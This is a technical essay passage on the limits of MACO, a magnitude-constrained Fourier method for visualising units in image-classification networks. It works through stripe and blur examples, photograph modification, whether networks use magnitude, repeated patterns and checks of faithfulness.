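The exclusion matters most for units that respond to a regular pattern. For example, a unit might detect vertical stripes, such as the slats of a blind, that form a single wave with 20 stripes across an image 224 pixels wide.

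If magnitudes fall in inverse proportion to frequency $f$, the energy of each wave is proportional to $1/f^2$. The sum of $1/f^2$ over all waves of up to 112 cycles, in every direction, is about 32. The stripes, at 20 cycles, occupy two entries in the Fourier transform, one for each sign of the frequency, and contribute $2/20^2 = 0.005$, or 0.016 per cent of the total energy.

Let the overall contrast of the picture, measured as the standard deviation of its pixels, be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stripes then rise and fall by only

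$$0.2\times\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{0.00016}\approx 0.0035$$

around the average brightness. An ordinary 256-level image has steps of 0.0039, so the stripes would be invisible. Under a norm constraint with the same contrast, all the energy could go into this one wave. The stripes would rise and fall by 0.28, about 80 times as much, and the picture would be a plain grating, which is the right answer.

MACO can improve on this a little by combining waves of similar frequency and direction, so that their stripes line up in one patch and cancel elsewhere. About 84 waves have between 16 and 24 cycles and are within 15 degrees of the right direction, and together they have 1.3 per cent of the energy. If all of that energy went into a sixteenth of the picture, the stripes there would rise and fall by about 0.13. They would be visible but uneven in width and direction, and the patch wouldn't reveal how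 narrowly the unit is tuned. Combining waves also works only if the unit responds to the neighbouring waves or covers too small an area to distinguish them.

A unit that ignores the position of the stripes is even harder to visualise. When the objective is a channel summed over all positions, shifting the stripes sideways hardly changes the result, so the response depends almost entirely on their magnitude. The best change for such a unit is always to strengthen the wave as it stands, so $\gamma$ equals $\varphi$ and MACO's gradient, $r|g|\sin(\gamma-\varphi)$, is zero. Without the random crops, the picture would stay as the random clouds it started from, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit has no clear function.

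The constraint can make the image for a blur-detecting unit misleading. The ideal picture would contain no fine detail, but MACO must include the prescribed amount. At best, it can pack the detail into one area and leave the rest smooth, and a viewer may mistake the busy area for the feature. The constraint also limits the contrast available to units that respond to dense fine texture. Packing a band of fine waves into a sixteenth of the picture raises its contrast there to four times the average, which may still be too low for some of these units.

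These units may all be ordinary, since blinds, fences and zebras are common in photographs. A photograph of a zebra has far more energy at the frequency of its stripes than the average over all photographs. MACO removes energy beyond that average, including some of the energy that makes particular photographs excite particular units.

This limitation is most serious for anyone looking for mistakes in a network. Suppose all the training images of one class came from a scanner that leaves faint, evenly spaced lines, and the network learned to rely on those lines. A visualisation should reveal this, but MACO can't make the lines any stronger than the average spectrum allows. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing a spurious feature may take an unnatural spectrum, and this concession therefore applies to MACO as well as to their scores. They also accept that a realistic picture isn't necessarily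 an effective explanation.

### Changing an existing photograph

*Feature Accentuation* compared three ways of modifying a photograph: changing its pixels directly, the Fourier method, and MACO. Its version of MACO fixed the magnitudes at those of the photograph instead of the ImageNet average. Changing the pixels directly produced adversarial noise. The Fourier method and MACO both made meaningful changes, but MACO's results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast. The paper suggests that MACO is "over-constrained" here, and uses the Fourier method for all its other experiments.

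A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a wave in the photograph has the coefficient $c$, and the optimiser wants to add a pattern with the coefficient $p$ at the same frequency. The result must have the same magnitude as before:

$$|c+p| = |c|$$

This is possible only if $|p|\le 2|c|$, and the change reaches that limit only when it completely reverses the wave. If the photograph has no energy at some frequency, nothing can be added at that frequency, so fine feathers, for example, can't appear in a photograph of a smooth sky. At frequencies where the photograph does have energy, each wave extends over the whole image, so a change of phase that helps in one place also alters the rest. This would explain both the weak contrast and the noise.

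The evidence for the comparison is slight. The researchers judged the results by eye on Inception-V1, a fairly old network on which the Fourier method already works well. They think MACO may still suit deeper networks. MACO is also less constrained when it starts from random phases, because there is no photograph to preserve.

Modifying a photograph, by whichever method, can also add features that the network did not detect in the original. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the class outputs that it inhibited most, including "school bus", the image changed to suit those classes. A viewer who saw only the result might think that the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends masking the changes with a map of where the feature was active in the original photograph.

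In a test with almost 300 people, participants chose correctly between two new images 58 per cent of the time when shown the modified photographs, 56 per cent when shown top dataset examples and 50 per cent when given no explanation. The test concerned photographs that excited a unit for unusual reasons, so it provides little evidence of how well either aid works for typical ones.

### Do networks use magnitude?

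Even if people recognise objects mainly by phase, how much the constraint hides depends on whether the network uses magnitude.

*Feature Accentuation* gives a small demonstration that early layers do respond to magnitude. It compares a uniform dark grey image, a uniform lighter grey one, and one with stripes of both shades. Measured pixel by pixel, the striped image is 0.71 times as far from each uniform image as they are from each other. In the network's early layers, however, the two uniform images are closer to each other than either is to the striped one. Apart from brightness, the striped image differs from them only in having energy at the frequencies that make up the stripes. Raising those magnitudes slightly above zero therefore changed the early activations more than a change in overall brightness did.

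This shows that early layers are sensitive to magnitude, but later layers may discard that information. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ResNets depend more on high frequencies than vision transformers do, and this finding is more relevant to the network's final decisions. But their filter removed the high-frequency waves entirely, so we can't tell whether the ResNets needed the magnitudes or the phases.

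The results for MACO are mixed. Fixing the magnitudes lowered FlexiViT's logits only slightly, but neurons inside ResNet-50 responded somewhat less to MACO's images than to those made with the Fourier method.

A direct test would need no optimisation. One could take photographs that excite a unit, keep their phases, replace their magnitudes with the ImageNet average, and run the new images through the network:

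$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi(x)}\big)$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ stands for the phases of the photograph $x$. If the unit responds to $x'$ about as strongly as to $x$, fixing the magnitudes removes little that the unit depends on. If the response falls sharply, MACO has probably removed something important to the unit. The test would be more informative if it also included the reverse hybrids, which combine the photograph's magnitudes with random phases. A unit that responds strongly to those depends mainly on magnitude, so there is little reason to trust its MACO picture.

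Until someone runs such a test on many units, it is hard to know how complete MACO's images are. The constraint probably does the least harm to images of object-class outputs and the most to images of early and middle channels that detect textures.

### Repeated patterns

If an image repeats the same dog's snout a dozen times, the unit may respond more to many snouts than to one. The repetition could also be a side effect of the random crops, because each crop has to excite the unit by itself.

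The crops have some influence on the images. *Feature Accentuation* found that smaller crops made the added details sharper, but using only small crops filled the image with tiny fragments of objects. Mixing the full range of sizes at every step gave the best balance. MACO originally drew its crops mostly from near the centre of the picture, while *Feature Accentuation* spread them evenly. When crops are concentrated near the centre, the optimiser gains less from putting copies at the edges.

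Tiling also occurs without the magnitude constraint. Görgün and colleagues saw repeated patterns from the Fourier method, which leaves the magnitudes free. The constraint may make tiling worse, though, because every wave covers the whole picture at full strength. Leaving a large area empty requires phases that make many waves cancel precisely there. Filling the area with another copy of the motif is probably easier.

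The unit being visualised also contributes to the tiling, because a ResNet averages its last grid of activations before computing the class scores. The tiling is then partly faithful to the network, since a photograph of ten strawberries may activate the "strawberry" output more than a photograph of one.

Two extra runs could separate these causes. In one, the user keeps the crops but maximises a single neuron instead of a whole channel or a class output. Copies outside that neuron's window don't raise its activation, so any that appear there must come from the crops. In the other, the user keeps the original objective but gives the network the whole image at every step. Any copies that remain come from the unit, or from the difficulty of leaving space empty. Counting the motifs in an area the size of one crop also helps. If there is usually only one, the crops are enough to explain the repetition,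 whereas several suggest that the unit favours repetition.

The crops probably determine the size and spacing of the copies, and the network's pooling is probably why adding copies increases the activation at all. A tiled picture is therefore evidence about the motif, but not about how many copies of it there should be.

### Checks for a MACO picture

The simplest check is to run the finished picture through the network, uncropped, and compare the unit's response with its responses to a few thousand photographs. A response far above that of any photograph suggests that the picture contains patterns that photographs lack. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations usually excite a unit far more than photographs do, although the gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A response far below that of the best photographs suggests that the picture is missing something, as it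 would be for the grating detector.

A response in the normal range is some evidence that an image is faithful, but not proof. Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful if the images excite the feature strongly enough on average, but noise can also do that for the wrong reasons.

MACO does not use the gradient for the magnitude of each wave, $|g|\cos(\gamma-\varphi)$, but this gradient can show what the constraint hides. The program already has $g$ from backpropagation, so a user can plot these values against frequency for the finished picture. Small values everywhere mean that different magnitudes would do little to increase the unit's activation. A sharp peak at 20 cycles would reveal the grating detector, even though the picture shows no stripes.

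High values at the finest frequencies are harder to interpret, because they could come from a real preference for fine texture or from the noise that the constraint is meant to exclude. If the photographs that excite the unit most also have unusually strong fine detail, the unit probably uses it. If they have an ordinary amount, the high values are more likely to come from noise.

A user could also repeat the optimisation with a different spectrum, either by making the magnitudes fall off more steeply or more gently with frequency, or by using the average magnitudes of the fifty photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Anything that appears under every spectrum is unlikely to be a product of the constraint. If stripes appear only with the spectrum from the unit's own photographs, the standard spectrum was suppressing them. Using those photographs takes more information from real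 images, but it still doesn't fix where anything appears in the optimised image.

The image should also depend on what the network has learned. *Feature Accentuation* replaced the weights of more and more layers with random values and repeated its optimisation for four kinds of bird. The images stopped changing towards the intended birds, as they should. The cloudy background in MACO's images would probably remain under the same test, and any part of an image that remains isn't evidence about the trained unit.

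For class outputs, the similarity check is also worth running. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new visualisation method. Computing all the correlations for their experiment would have taken about 1,800 years, but a sample of ten classes was enough to show the effect.

Another piece of advice is to use visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. A user who guesses from a MACO image that a unit detects fur should write the guess down before looking at the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and then test it on new photographs of fur without a dog, a dog with its coat smoothed out, and other textures that resemble fur. The test should include photographs that activate the unit only moderately, because the unit's strongest response alone doesn't determine how it behaves at lower activations.
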